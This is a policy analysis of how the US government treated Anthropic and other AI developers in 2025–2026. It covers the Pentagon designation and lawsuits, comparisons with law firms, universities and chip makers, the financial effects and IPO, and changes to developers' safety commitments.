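Some of the administration's most valuable help doesn't depend on a company's behavior. If the Justice Department defeats Colorado's law in the case it joined on xAI's side, Anthropic will be free of that law too. Trump's June 2026 order against mandatory licenses for new models also covered Anthropic, although Lutnick's export controls soon came close to imposing such a license.

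Anthropic, which had opposed the federal moratorium on state AI laws, did not want all of this help. Officials couldn't have withheld the help from Anthropic, but they weren't rewarding the company either.

The military boycott was also incomplete. At the end of April, two months after the ban, Axios reported that the Pentagon was still using Anthropic's models while the litigation continued. The NSA was reportedly using Mythos by May, but DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that parts of the agency had lost access to Mythos 5 by late June.

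### Money, connections and manners

Anthropic differed from its competitors in other ways than its refusal, and any of them might explain how officials treated it.

Political donations are the most obvious difference between Anthropic and the other companies. Altman, Google and Microsoft each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to a pro-Trump political group in 2025. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favor AI regulation, less than two weeks before Hegseth's ultimatum. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei blamed the administration's hostility partly on Anthropic's failure to donate to Trump or offer him "dictator-style praise". He later apologized for the memo's tone.

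Donations poorly predict how the government treated each company. Google donated, and the Justice Department still tried to break it up. Musk gave more than anyone and was still threatened. Anthropic gave Trump nothing and received a $200 million agreement in July 2025. Lobbying explains even less, since Anthropic and OpenAI each spent roughly $3 million on it in 2025.

Personal connections may have helped some suppliers. Altman stood beside Trump at the White House in January 2025 to announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centers. Warren asked Hegseth whether anyone at the Pentagon had discussed the Reflection agreement with Donald Trump Jr. or his representatives, though she offered no evidence that they had. Such connections could explain why Reflection made the list without a public model, but not why the Pentagon turned against a supplier it had been happy with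 for two years.

Anthropic's manner is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Kahn, who blames the conflict largely on Anthropic's refusal to court Trump, found no other technology company that officials had attacked in the same way. Michael called Amodei a liar with a "God-complex", and Hegseth called him "an ideological lunatic" at a congressional hearing in April. OpenAI also opposed the designation and claimed red lines, but it praised the Pentagon's intentions while doing so. Microsoft went further by filing a court brief supporting Anthropic in March, and it was on the Pentagon's list in May.

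Microsoft's case suggests that a company could disagree with the government in public as long as it signed. There is also some evidence that insults did not always come with penalties. Trump mocked Amodei as a "perfect little angel" in September 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*), and a month later the GSA expanded its agreement with Anthropic. Anthropic's manner probably made the February penalties harsher and the June crisis worse. But if Anthropic had not refused the terms, officials probably would not have gone beyond the kind of abuse Sacks had been posting since October 2025, which is not known to have lost Anthropic any contracts.

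### The four predictions

**Developers that refuse the government's terms lose benefits beyond the deal in dispute.** This happened to Anthropic in February and March 2026, when civilian agencies dropped Claude and Hegseth told military contractors to cut all commercial ties with the company. But the prediction needs a narrower definition of refusal, because OpenAI and Google also refused some uses or projects without any known loss of benefits. OpenAI kept its models away from the NSA and retained its own filters, and Google withdrew from a drone competition.

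Accepting the government's terms did not fully protect developers. The FTC subpoenaed OpenAI, the Justice Department kept pursuing Google, and the White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. But signing seems to have protected companies from the Pentagon's anger, since the government has not designated any developer that signed as a security risk or told its business partners to abandon it.

**A developer that refuses and then gives way gets its benefits back.** Anthropic gave way on how it releases dangerous models, and the Commerce Department lifted its controls. By September Lutnick was describing the company and Trump as "in tune", according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). Anthropic did not give way on surveillance and weapons, and the Pentagon continued to exclude it. Both outcomes fit the prediction, but relations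 began to improve before any known concession. Lin's injunction had also already suspended Trump's order, so civilian agencies could have returned to Claude even if the White House's attitude had not changed. Nobody can test the most important part of the prediction unless Anthropic accepts the Pentagon's term.

The government did not withhold the main benefits from Anthropic, which refused its terms. Anthropic continued to benefit from the campaign against state laws and kept its civilian sales channel. The government did withhold new classified military work, which brings prestige and some revenue but is a small part of what Washington can do for an AI developer.

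These judgments depend on one clear case of refusal, and Anthropic was unusual in almost every relevant way. It refused the any-lawful-use term, criticized the administration, supported regulation, gave no money to Trump and built the model that most alarmed officials. Comparing it with four cooperative companies can't show which of these differences mattered. Microsoft and Musk help a little, because each clashed with the government without refusing its terms on AI. The comparison lacks a developer that refused the any-lawful-use term quietly. Warren asked Hegseth whether the Pentagon had failed to reach an agreement with any other AI companies, and if so, why.

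## How did law firms, universities and chip makers fare when offered similar terms?

Anthropic is the only AI developer known to have refused the Pentagon's terms outright, but other organizations have refused the Trump administration's demands. In 2025, officials threatened law firms and universities with the loss of federal money, contracts or access, and offered relief to those that made concessions. Some settled and others sued. Chip makers gave the government a share of their revenue or stock in exchange for its help.

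### The orders against law firms

In March and April 2025, Trump signed executive orders against Perkins Coie, Paul Weiss, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey because he objected to their clients or to lawyers they had employed who had investigated him. The orders sought to strip the firms' lawyers of security clearances, restrict their access to federal buildings and cancel government contracts, according to States United's *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*. They also directed agencies to make contractors disclose any business with the firms. This gave companies that sold to the government a reason to hire other lawyers, much as Hegseth's contractor ban later gave military suppliers a reason to avoid Claude.

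Paul Weiss settled within a week of Trump's order against it, and he then withdrew the order. The firm argued that providing $40 million in free legal work was far less harmful than losing clients and lawyers might have been. Eight more firms then settled, although Trump had not issued an order against any of them.

| Firms | Free legal work pledged by each |
|---|---|
| Paul Weiss | $40 million |
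| Skadden, Willkie Farr, Milbank, Cadwalader | $100 million |
| Kirkland & Ellis, Latham & Watkins, Simpson Thacher, A&O Shearman | $125 million |

The pledges add up to $940 million. Axios' *As Big Law folds to Trump, some D.C. firms are fighting* (2025) observed that Trump got bigger concessions from the later firms even though he had less leverage over them. Some faced only an investigation of their diversity policies, a much milder threat than losing clearances. Each settlement apparently made the next firm more willing to concede.

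The other four firms sued, and each won in district court before a different judge. President George W. Bush had appointed two of the judges. In WilmerHale's case, the court found that Trump had retaliated against the firm in violation of its First and Fifth Amendment rights, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Federal Court Overturns Trump Executive Order Targeting WilmerHale*. WilmerHale now represents Anthropic in its dispute with the government.

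Newsday reported that the Justice Department dropped its appeals in early March 2026 and resumed them a day later without explanation. The department argued in its brief that courts cannot tell a president what to say or how to handle security clearances. The D.C. Circuit heard the four cases together on May 14. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* thought the government's best chance was to restore the part of the orders that revoked clearances. The firms were still waiting for a decision in July.

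Judge Neomi Rao sat on that panel and later joined the majority that upheld Anthropic's section 4713 designation. A ruling for the firms could help Anthropic argue that the government punished it for speech. But the government's position is strongest on clearances, the part of the law firm cases that most resembles Anthropic's exclusion from military systems.

### What the settling firms got

Trump didn't impose an order on any of the nine firms after they settled. But this was a limited advantage, because the firms that sued were also mostly free of their orders within weeks, after judges temporarily blocked them.

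The settlements also lost the firms some business. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that at least 11 large companies were moving work away from firms that had settled. But Best Law Firms' *Trump's Campaign Against Big Law Isn't Over* noted that several of those firms still expected strong financial results for the year, so the lost work evidently did them little immediate damage.

The firms may also have delivered less than the totals suggest. ABA Journal's *What pro bono is BigLaw providing under Trump deals?* found that some were helping the Commerce Department with Trump's trade deals. That is very different from the work Trump had announced, such as helping veterans and fighting antisemitism. The article also found that most firms had not responded to requests from the Oversight Project, a conservative watchdog group. Cadwalader has since merged with Hogan Lovells, which says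 Cadwalader's promises don't bind the merged firm.

A larger problem came on July 1, 2026, when the Justice Department subpoenaed 14 firms, including all nine that had settled. It demanded their communications with Boris Epshteyn, Trump's personal lawyer, who had negotiated the settlements while holding no government job. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *DOJ Subpoenas 14 Law Firms Over Trump Executive Orders and Deals*, the department also demanded records of how the firms carried out their agreements and ordered their leaders to give depositions in August.

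The subpoenas grew out of a lawsuit by the American Bar Association (ABA), which accuses the administration of intimidating law firms. The ABA had asked for Epshteyn's communications, and the department said the ABA should get them from its own members. Some settling firms feared that Trump would issue an order against them if they resisted, according to New York Times reporting quoted in Techdirt's *To Dodge A Fight With Trump, Law Firms Cut Deals* (2026).

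The subpoenas show that settling didn't protect a firm from further government demands, but they aren't good evidence that officials had turned against the firms that settled. The four firms that sued received subpoenas too, and the main target seems to have been the ABA. Firms that had already beaten Trump in court were freer to fight a subpoena, however, because they had no agreement with him to endanger.

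Firms that settled also came under pressure from Democrats. Raw Story's *Law firms that caved to Trump about to 'face plant'* (2026) reports that three Democrats in Congress complained in October 2026 that Kirkland had refused to hand over documents about its agreement. In the week of the midterm elections, one of them, Representative Jamie Raskin, said the firms could expect subpoenas from the House Judiciary Committee in 2027 (Political Wire, *Subpoenas Coming for Law Firms Who Capitulated to Trump*, 2026).

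The law firm Covington & Burling comes closest to having quietly refused the government's terms, which no AI developer has done. In February 2025, Trump suspended the security clearances of Covington lawyers who had helped Jack Smith, the prosecutor who brought two criminal cases against him. The firm neither sued nor announced a settlement, and Trump did not follow up with a broader order. But it is not publicly known whether officials offered the firm terms, so its silence can't be called a refusal.

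### Columbia and Harvard

On March 7, 2025, the administration canceled about $400 million of Columbia University's grants and contracts, saying the university had failed to protect Jewish students from harassment. Two weeks later, Columbia agreed to most of the government's demands. It restricted masks at protests, gave campus officers the power to arrest people and appointed an official to review its Middle East programs.

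Columbia did not get the money back right away and had to negotiate for another four months. In July it agreed to pay $200 million over three years, plus $21 million to settle claims by Jewish employees. It admitted no wrongdoing and accepted an independent monitor. In return, the government restored most of the canceled grants and let the university compete for new ones. Columbia agreed to pay more than half as much as it had lost in March, but much of its roughly $1.3 billion a year in federal research funding had also been at risk.

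In April 2025, Trump administration officials demanded that Harvard change its hiring, admissions and governance, and that it allow an outside audit of the range of viewpoints on campus. Harvard rejected the demands on April 14, and the government froze about $2.2 billion in grants within hours. Officials also tried to stop the university from enrolling foreign students.

Harvard sued, and in September 2025 Judge Allison Burroughs ruled that the freeze was unlawful retaliation. She found that the government had used antisemitism as a "smokescreen" for an ideological attack on universities. Agencies began to restore the grants, and the government appealed that December.

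Harvard's win did not end its conflict with the administration. In February 2026, Trump demanded $1 billion from the university, twice the amount the two sides had discussed the previous year, and the Justice Department sued it for admissions records. Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would end its military education programs there, and later that month he gave Anthropic its ultimatum.

Settling did not end the demands on universities either. Brown and the University of Pennsylvania made agreements with the administration in July 2025. In October, officials sent them a new "compact", which offered preference in federal funding to universities that froze tuition, limited foreign enrollment and changed how they treated conservative ideas. Both declined. The administration presented the compact as an invitation and did not immediately cancel their earlier agreements, so it was more a further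 request than a breach of those agreements. Columbia wasn't among the nine universities that first received the compact.

Harvard kept control over its hiring and admissions, but the government continued to attack it. Columbia got its funding back but had to accept a monitor. A richer university can more easily refuse the government's terms, as Harvard did, and Harvard had an endowment of more than $50 billion.

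### Chip makers and the price of help

Nvidia and AMD needed the government's permission to sell AI chips to China. In April 2025, the Commerce Department told Nvidia it needed a license to export the H20, a chip the company had weakened to comply with earlier export rules. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in unsold stock and purchase commitments. In August, Trump confirmed he would allow the sales if Nvidia and AMD gave the government 15% of the revenue. He said he had first asked for 20%.

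The government would collect $150 million on $1 billion of sales, but it is hard to see how that protects national security. If the chips are dangerous in Chinese hands, collecting 15% of the price doesn't make them safer, and if they aren't, there was little reason to require a license. The administration answered that the H20 was an old chip and that selling it kept Chinese developers dependent on American technology, which is a reason to allow the sales but not to charge a fee.

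The arrangement also had a legal problem, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the main export control law forbids charging for license applications. Nvidia said later that month that the government had not published any rule putting the arrangement into effect. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, so Nvidia got little from the concession.

In December 2025, Trump offered to allow sales of the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, this time for 25% of the revenue. The administration found a better legal route in January by putting a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips. Nvidia's chips are made mostly in Taiwan, so the government could tax them as imports when they passed through the US on their way to China.

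On August 7, 2025, Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign because of his investments in Chinese companies. Tan visited the White House four days later, and on August 22 Intel agreed to give the government a stake of about 10%. The government received 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, roughly $4 below the market price.

The government paid for its $8.9 billion stake in Intel with money that the company had largely been promised already. About $5.7 billion came from grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support American chip factories, and $3.2 billion from a program to make secure chips for the military. Lutnick argued that taxpayers should get shares in return for such large subsidies. That principle is reasonable for a new subsidy, but the government applied it to awards it had already made. In exchange for the shares, the government also dropped profit-sharing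 and repayment conditions attached to the original grants.

The deals with chip makers look more like bargaining than punishment. None of the three companies is known to have refused, so it is unclear what would have happened if one had. Officials were willing to attach new terms to help the government had already promised, and to raise the price of a license from one deal to the next.

### Do political ties normally bring benefits?

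American companies sought political favors long before Trump's second term, so some of this treatment may be ordinary. *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (2025), by Veljko Fotak and colleagues, examines exemptions from Trump's tariffs on Chinese goods, which companies could apply for during his first term. The paper matches about 7,000 applications by publicly traded companies with the companies' earlier campaign donations, and controls for other differences between the applicants.

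The government approved about 15% of the applications. A company whose donations to Republicans were one standard deviation higher was about 4 percentage points more likely to get an exemption, while one whose donations to Democrats were higher by the same measure was more than 3 points less likely. This difference between the parties points to political favoritism, because if donors were simply better at filling out applications, donations to either party should have gone with more approvals. It doesn't prove favoritism, because the researchers couldn't assign donations at random.

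The pattern predates Trump. *Politically Connected Boards of Directors and the Allocation of Procurement Contracts* (2013), by Eitan Goldman, Jörg Rocholl and Jongil So, examined federal contracts after Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994. It classified large companies by the party with which their directors had held political posts. After the election, companies connected to Republicans won considerably more federal business, while those connected to Democrats lost business.

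Given these studies, Anthropic's lack of Republican ties plausibly hurts it in any contest for federal favors. But the tariff effect raised a company's chances only from about 15% to 19%. Favoritism of that size can't explain a ban on a supplier the Pentagon had relied on for two years.

### What carries over to AI developers

The law firm and university cases support the view that courts best protect those who refuse the government's terms when officials punish them in ways that go beyond the original dispute. Both rulings in Anthropic's cases fit that pattern.

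Anthropic also had a weaker legal claim to its military business than the law firms had to their clearances and contracts, because the terms it refused concerned the military's own use of its model. A military buyer has a strong interest in what a model will do when an officer uses it, whereas the government has no legitimate interest in choosing a law firm's other clients. Harvard and the law firms did not have to overcome such a strong interest in every part of their cases.

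AI developers have more bargaining power than the law firms did because there are fewer of them. Trump could pressure dozens of large law firms and did not need any particular one, so later firms conceded more than Paul Weiss had. The Pentagon had only a handful of developers that could replace Claude, and OpenAI got a stronger limit on surveillance three days after its first agreement. A developer that signs while the government is short of suppliers can probably get better terms than one that signs after several competitors have.

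Delay also harms an AI developer more than a law firm. A law firm that wins after a year can still offer clients much the same service. While Anthropic waits for the courts, its competitors are installing their models on the classified networks where Claude used to have a head start.

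## What did the conflict cost Anthropic, and who took its side?

Anthropic told judges in March 2026 that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars that year. Eight months later it held the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record. The IPO does not show that the company exaggerated, because its estimate assumed that the whole ban would stay in force, and a judge blocked most of it within a month.

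### What Anthropic predicted

In sworn estimates summarized by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic expected to lose "50–100 percent" of its revenue from defense contractors and other clients connected to the Pentagon, and "multiple billions of dollars" of 2026 revenue in total. Both figures depended on losing all business with federal agencies and defense contractors. The wide percentage range suggests that the company was guessing, which is understandable two weeks after an unprecedented order.

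Anthropic's revenue was running at roughly $14 billion a year in February, according to the news aggregator Particle News, so a loss of $3 billion would have been more than a fifth of that.

Hegseth's contractor ban also covered Anthropic's suppliers, which posed a greater danger to the company than lost sales. Nvidia does business with the military and also sells Anthropic the chips it runs on. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) pointed out that Hegseth's words, taken literally, would have ended those chip sales, which were vital to Anthropic's survival. The ban never stopped Nvidia from selling to Anthropic.

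### What it lost

The actual losses are smaller and better documented. The Pentagon canceled its contracts, including the agreement worth up to $200 million. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that by June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. Civilian agencies also stopped using Claude, at least until the March injunction.

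Judge Lin also listed several effects on private customers, which the government did not dispute:

- Defense contractors began reviewing their use of Claude, and many looked for ways to end it.
- One partner, which had been paying Anthropic several million dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its work on a Food and Drug Administration contract.
- More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to express "deep fear, confusion, and doubt" about being associated with it. Some investors had similar worries.

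Lin wrote in the heading of this part of her ruling that the measures "threaten to cripple" Anthropic, but she described the billions as a loss the company feared, not one it had suffered. The partner is her only specific example of a private customer that switched. Customers who called with worries did not necessarily cancel their contracts, although some may later have bought less without saying why.

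The D.C. Circuit had been less persuaded of the harm in April, when it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation. It saw only "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". The court accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, because the company could not recover its losses from the government even if it won. But it found the amount unclear, citing Amodei's public assurance to customers on March 5 that the "vast majority" of them would be unaffected.

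Amodei's assurance and the sworn estimates are easier to reconcile than they look, because he was describing only the formal designation, while the estimates also covered Trump's order and Hegseth's contractor ban. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only a designation, and by then Lin had blocked the other measures. "Relatively contained" fairly describes what remained in April, but not what Anthropic had faced in the first week of March. Anthropic also had obvious reasons to reassure its customers and to emphasize the harm to a judge.

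### Did the ban slow Anthropic down?

Anthropic's annualized revenue, which is revenue from a recent month or so scaled up to a full year, rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $65 billion in July 2026, according to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*. Weiss adds that Anthropic apparently counts some sales through cloud partners in full, while its peers count only their own share, which inflates Anthropic's revenue relative to theirs.

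Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The loss came from renting computing power at short notice and was unrelated to the Pentagon. At that quarter's rate of revenue, Anthropic took in $200 million, the maximum value of its two-year Pentagon agreement, in just over a day.

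None of this shows that the ban was harmless, because nobody can observe the revenue Anthropic would have had without it. Anthropic's reported revenue for the third quarter was $17.0 billion. If it would have been $18 billion without the ban, the conflict cost Anthropic $1 billion, even though sales still grew quickly. If it would have been only $16.5 billion, the publicity helped the company more than the ban hurt it.

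The full ban also lasted less than four weeks, from February 27 to March 26. Revenue in July or September therefore doesn't show what would have happened if every federal agency and defense contractor had been forced to give up Claude for the year, and Anthropic's prediction of billions in losses has not been properly tested.

Some evidence suggests that the cost to Anthropic was modest. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store on February 28, the day after the ban, according to an article reposted by Lightsource. The D.C. Circuit cited a trade publication's suggestion that the forgone $200 million might be "the best marketing spend in Silicon Valley for years". The download ranking is limited evidence, though, because a free download brings in no money by itself and Anthropic depends heavily on business customers and programmers.

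A shortage of computing power probably mattered more. Particle News reports that demand was straining Anthropic's supply. A company that can't serve everyone who wants its product loses less when one customer leaves, because it can sell that capacity to another.

Growth slowed in the third quarter, to about 45% over three months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this mostly to customers' dislike of several Claude models, Fable 5's problems over data retention, and OpenAI's release of an impressive competitor. That is one commentator's judgment, but it is more plausible than blaming the Pentagon designation, which had already been in force through months of much faster growth. The June export controls are harder to rule out as a contributor, because they took Anthropic's newest public model off the market for more than two weeks.

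A better test would compare Anthropic's sales to defense contractors with its sales to similar companies that do no military work. If sales to the contractors fell behind after February, the difference would be a reasonable estimate of the damage.

### What Anthropic told investors

In the prospectus for its planned share sale, Anthropic wrote that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of Trump's order and the designation (*Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, a 2026 Reuters report carried in Business Standard). It also cited the June export controls and warned that the government could take similar action again.

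The public version of the S-1 followed on October 26, with about 94 of its roughly 300 pages given to risks. In it, Anthropic warned that the Pentagon dispute could lead customers to delay purchases, forgo them, or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Demands for extra protection would hurt Anthropic even if the customers stayed. A bank, for example, might keep using Claude but insist on the right to leave without penalty if the government acts against Anthropic again.

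Anthropic also said it could be "disproportionately or selectively targeted" because of its positions on AI safety. Axios, quoted in Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026), reported that the company had no plans to change its behavior.

These passages are weak evidence of actual damage. Companies list every risk they can, partly because investors can sue over one they left out, and Anthropic says only that harm "may" occur. The News International's *Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO* (2026) notes that such warnings are common, particularly among government contractors. But few contractors can cite a presidential order and a forced shutdown from the same year as examples of the risk.

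Investors bought Anthropic's stock despite the warnings. On November 17, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) listed a planned offering of 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Two days later, the offering had grown to 980 million shares at $83, which raised about $81 billion. The stock rose 17% on its first day and valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). In February, just before the ban, investors had valued the company at $380 billion, according to the investment site Kalkine.

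The D.C. Circuit had upheld the surviving designation two months before the offering, so buyers knew about it and evidently thought Anthropic could prosper without the Pentagon. They might have paid more if the government had never tried to cut the company off, but neither the share price nor the revenue shows whether they would have.

### What a defense contractor can still do with Claude

The section 4713 designation still keeps Claude out of Pentagon work, but the D.C. Circuit noted in April that contractors could use Claude in their work for other customers.

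It is hard to tell where Pentagon work begins. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed by four technology trade associations, explains the rules. Under the regulations, a section 4713 finding applies to anything a contractor uses "as part of the performance of" the contract it covers. The law also covers software and services in which information technology is only "embedded or incidental". Section 3252 is narrower because its regulations exclude equipment that a contractor acquires incidentally. Amodei relied on that limit when he reassured customers in Anthropic's March 5 statement, but section 3252 no longer applies to Anthropic.

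For an aircraft manufacturer that builds both fighters and airliners, the rules would work out roughly like this:

| Use of Claude | Under the surviving designation |
|---|---|
| Writing software for a fighter it is building for the Pentagon | Forbidden |
| Analyzing test data to fulfill a Pentagon contract | Forbidden |
| Designing an airliner for commercial customers | Allowed |
| Working on a contract for a civilian agency such as NASA | Allowed |
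| Running a company-wide scheduling system that fighter engineers also use | Unclear |

The last row accounts for most of the expense. The manufacturer could keep separate tools for separate teams, train its staff to respect the boundary and check that they do. It could also decide that Claude isn't worth the trouble and buy one competing model for everybody. It would then be giving up far more than the law requires, and Anthropic would lose the airliner business as well.

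### Who supported Anthropic in court

Outsiders can file briefs in a case that affects them or interests them, known as amicus briefs. The docket at the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse shows 15 such briefs for Anthropic when the D.C. Circuit took up the merits in April 2026, and one for the government. Anthropic's supporters included:

- former civilian heads of the armed services, whom retired senior officers had joined in an earlier brief, and Leon Panetta, who ran the Pentagon and the CIA under President Barack Obama
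- 149 former judges
- the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and other free speech groups
- the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, together with Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI Action Plan
- the Cato Institute and the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation, which favor smaller government
- Catholic moral theologians
- a group of investors, along with the American Federation of Teachers
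- employees of OpenAI and Google, writing for themselves and not for their employers

The people who signed these briefs agree on little else, so the case is hard to dismiss as a partisan quarrel. Support from Ball and the Foundation for American Innovation is especially strong evidence of this, because they broadly share the administration's aim of American dominance in AI. Anthropic still lost this case by two votes to one.

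The trade associations, which represent many companies that sell to the government, objected that the Pentagon had turned a disagreement over contract terms into a finding of national security risk while skipping the steps Congress required. If an agency can do that, they argued, the procurement rules protect no one, and technology companies will reconsider whether government business is worth the risk. They also said their members were having trouble working out what to do about products that already contained work done with Claude.

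The associations' complaint about compliance costs is convincing, but their prediction that companies would turn away from government work looks less so, at least for the largest companies. Nine days after the associations filed their brief, the Pentagon announced its agreements with eight technology companies. Smaller suppliers may have reacted differently, since they have less to gain from staying.

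In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies filed a brief arguing that the measures would discourage debate among the people who best understand the technology and how it could go catastrophically wrong. Lin cited their brief and one from the trade associations as evidence that the measures would deter others from speaking.

The government's only outside supporter in the D.C. Circuit was Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who made the argument about a private veto over lawful military operations. The count is lopsided partly because the government has the Justice Department to argue for it. Contractors that agreed with Hegseth also had little need to say so in court, while those that disagreed could let a trade association speak for them rather than sign a brief against their customer.

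### California's partnership

Anthropic also formed a partnership with the state of California. *Newsom bets California government on Anthropic AI* (Chakraborty, 2026) reported it on June 29, 2026, while the federal export controls still kept Fable 5 offline. The article described the partnership as the latest step in Governor Gavin Newsom's effort to make California a testing ground for AI in government.

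A federal supply chain designation doesn't bind a state spending its own money, so Newsom was free to buy what Hegseth had rejected. He is also one of Trump's most prominent Democratic opponents, and he had signed SB 53, the safety law that Anthropic supported. The partnership gave Anthropic a large public customer at a useful time, but it may also have confirmed some officials' belief that the company was politically opposed to them. State patronage can depend on politics as much as federal patronage does, and Newsom's term ends in January 2027.

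### Could a smaller developer have held out?

Anthropic was unusually well equipped for the conflict. It had raised $30 billion weeks before the ban. Amazon and Google owned large stakes in it and had strong reason to keep supplying it with computing power during the litigation. According to Mowshowitz, it had about $131 billion on hand by October.

A hypothetical startup has $50 million in annual revenue, including $20 million from contractors that use its model in Pentagon work. It has $30 million in the bank and spends $2 million a month more than it earns, which is normal for a young company and gives it 15 months to raise more money. In early March, the Pentagon designates it under section 4713, and it loses the entire $20 million a year. It now loses about $3.7 million a month and will run out of money in early November. Even on an expedited schedule, the D.C. Circuit took until late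 September to rule on Anthropic's petition, and by late November it had still not decided whether to rehear the case.

That leaves out legal fees and nervous customers. It also assumes that the startup can't raise more money, which is likely. Axios wrote in March that venture capitalists used to avoid most startups that depended on government because they considered politics and procurement too unpredictable, and that many had abandoned this caution only in the past few years. A startup fighting the Pentagon would remind them why they had been cautious. Even if the startup won, it couldn't recover the lost revenue from the government.

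A small developer would have some advantages. If it had no military customers, it would lose very little from the designation that survived in Anthropic's case. It could ask for the same injunction that Anthropic obtained 17 days after suing, and a civil liberties group might represent it for free. But a startup whose chip supplier or cloud provider took Hegseth's post literally might not survive 17 days, and it would be much less likely than Anthropic to persuade that company to wait.

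A small developer would also lack a model like Mythos, which gave officials outside the Pentagon a reason to start talking to Anthropic again. Most small developers would probably accept the any-lawful-use term before the deadline, and the public might never learn that they had objected.

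## Has government pressure changed how developers handle safety?

Government pressure has changed large developers' conduct in opposite directions. The Pentagon got them to loosen their limits on military use, while the White House and the Commerce Department got them to take more precautions before releasing powerful models. Anthropic's most criticized retreat on safety, the end of its promise to pause development, seems to have had causes other than government pressure. Any account of these changes has to rely mostly on large companies' published policies, contracts and court filings, because developers that give in privately leave little evidence.

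### What changed, and why

| Change | When | Evidence of government pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops most of its limits on military use | During the talks that began in fall 2025 | Strong: the Pentagon demanded that it drop all of them |
| Anthropic drops its commitment to pause development | February 24, 2026 | None beyond the date |
| OpenAI accepts "all lawful purposes" | February 27, 2026 | Strong: Hegseth required such a term |
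| Google reportedly agrees to adjust its filters on request | April 2026 | Fairly strong: the promise is reportedly in a Pentagon contract |
| Anthropic strengthens Fable 5's filter and promises earlier testing | June 2026 | Strong: the government lifted its export controls in return |
| OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to approved customers | June 2026 | Strong: officials asked for the delay |
| Anthropic drafts a bill that makes officials go to court before they can block a model | Leaked in October 2026 | Moderate: the company cited the risk of abuse |

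Developers had begun to welcome military work before Hegseth threatened any of them. OpenAI removed its general ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, when Biden was president. Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance in February 2025, citing global competition. Both companies wanted the Pentagon as a customer and might have accepted broad terms without pressure. Anthropic is a clearer case of pressure, because it gave up most of its military restrictions only after the Pentagon demanded it. It kept its last two prohibitions despite the government's ban.

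The June restrictions made two powerful models harder to misuse, which many critics of the administration would welcome. But Lutnick published no standard for a safe release, so other developers can't tell what would satisfy him.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for preventing catastrophes. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, the original policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections that a model at each level would need. If Anthropic couldn't put those protections in place before reaching the next level, it would pause development and deployment. For example, if a planned model seemed likely to help amateurs make biological weapons, Anthropic would have had to wait until it could prevent thieves from stealing the model.

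Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the pause commitment. It took effect on February 24, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, and ForkLog's *Anthropic Eases AI Safety Rules Amid Pentagon Pressure* reported the two events together. The shared date is weak evidence that one caused the other. Hegseth wanted unrestricted use of Anthropic's models, which dropping the commitment did not give him. Anthropic also cannot have written the policy in response to a meeting held the same day, although the two sides had been arguing for months by then.

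Anthropic told Business Insider that it made the change because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI was on good terms with the administration at the time, so competition is a likelier explanation for both changes than official hostility.

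The administration may still have contributed indirectly, through Trump's effort to get rid of state AI laws. A developer that pauses alone falls behind competitors that don't. A law that bound all of them would solve this problem, but Congress had passed no federal AI law.

Still, Anthropic's explanation is convenient. A promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and competition is the most obvious reason it would. Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise.

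The company did take on some new duties in the revision: a public safety roadmap, risk reports and rules for outside review of those reports. Anthropic (2026) presented the revision as a way to increase "the transparency and accountability of our decision-making". All three measures were still in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on April 2, weeks after the ban. They help outsiders learn what risks Anthropic is taking, but they do not adequately replace a commitment to stop.

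### Positions on regulation

Anthropic kept calling for regulation after the ban. It had mostly asked for disclosure rules before February 2026, and its public proposals in June and November were much stricter.

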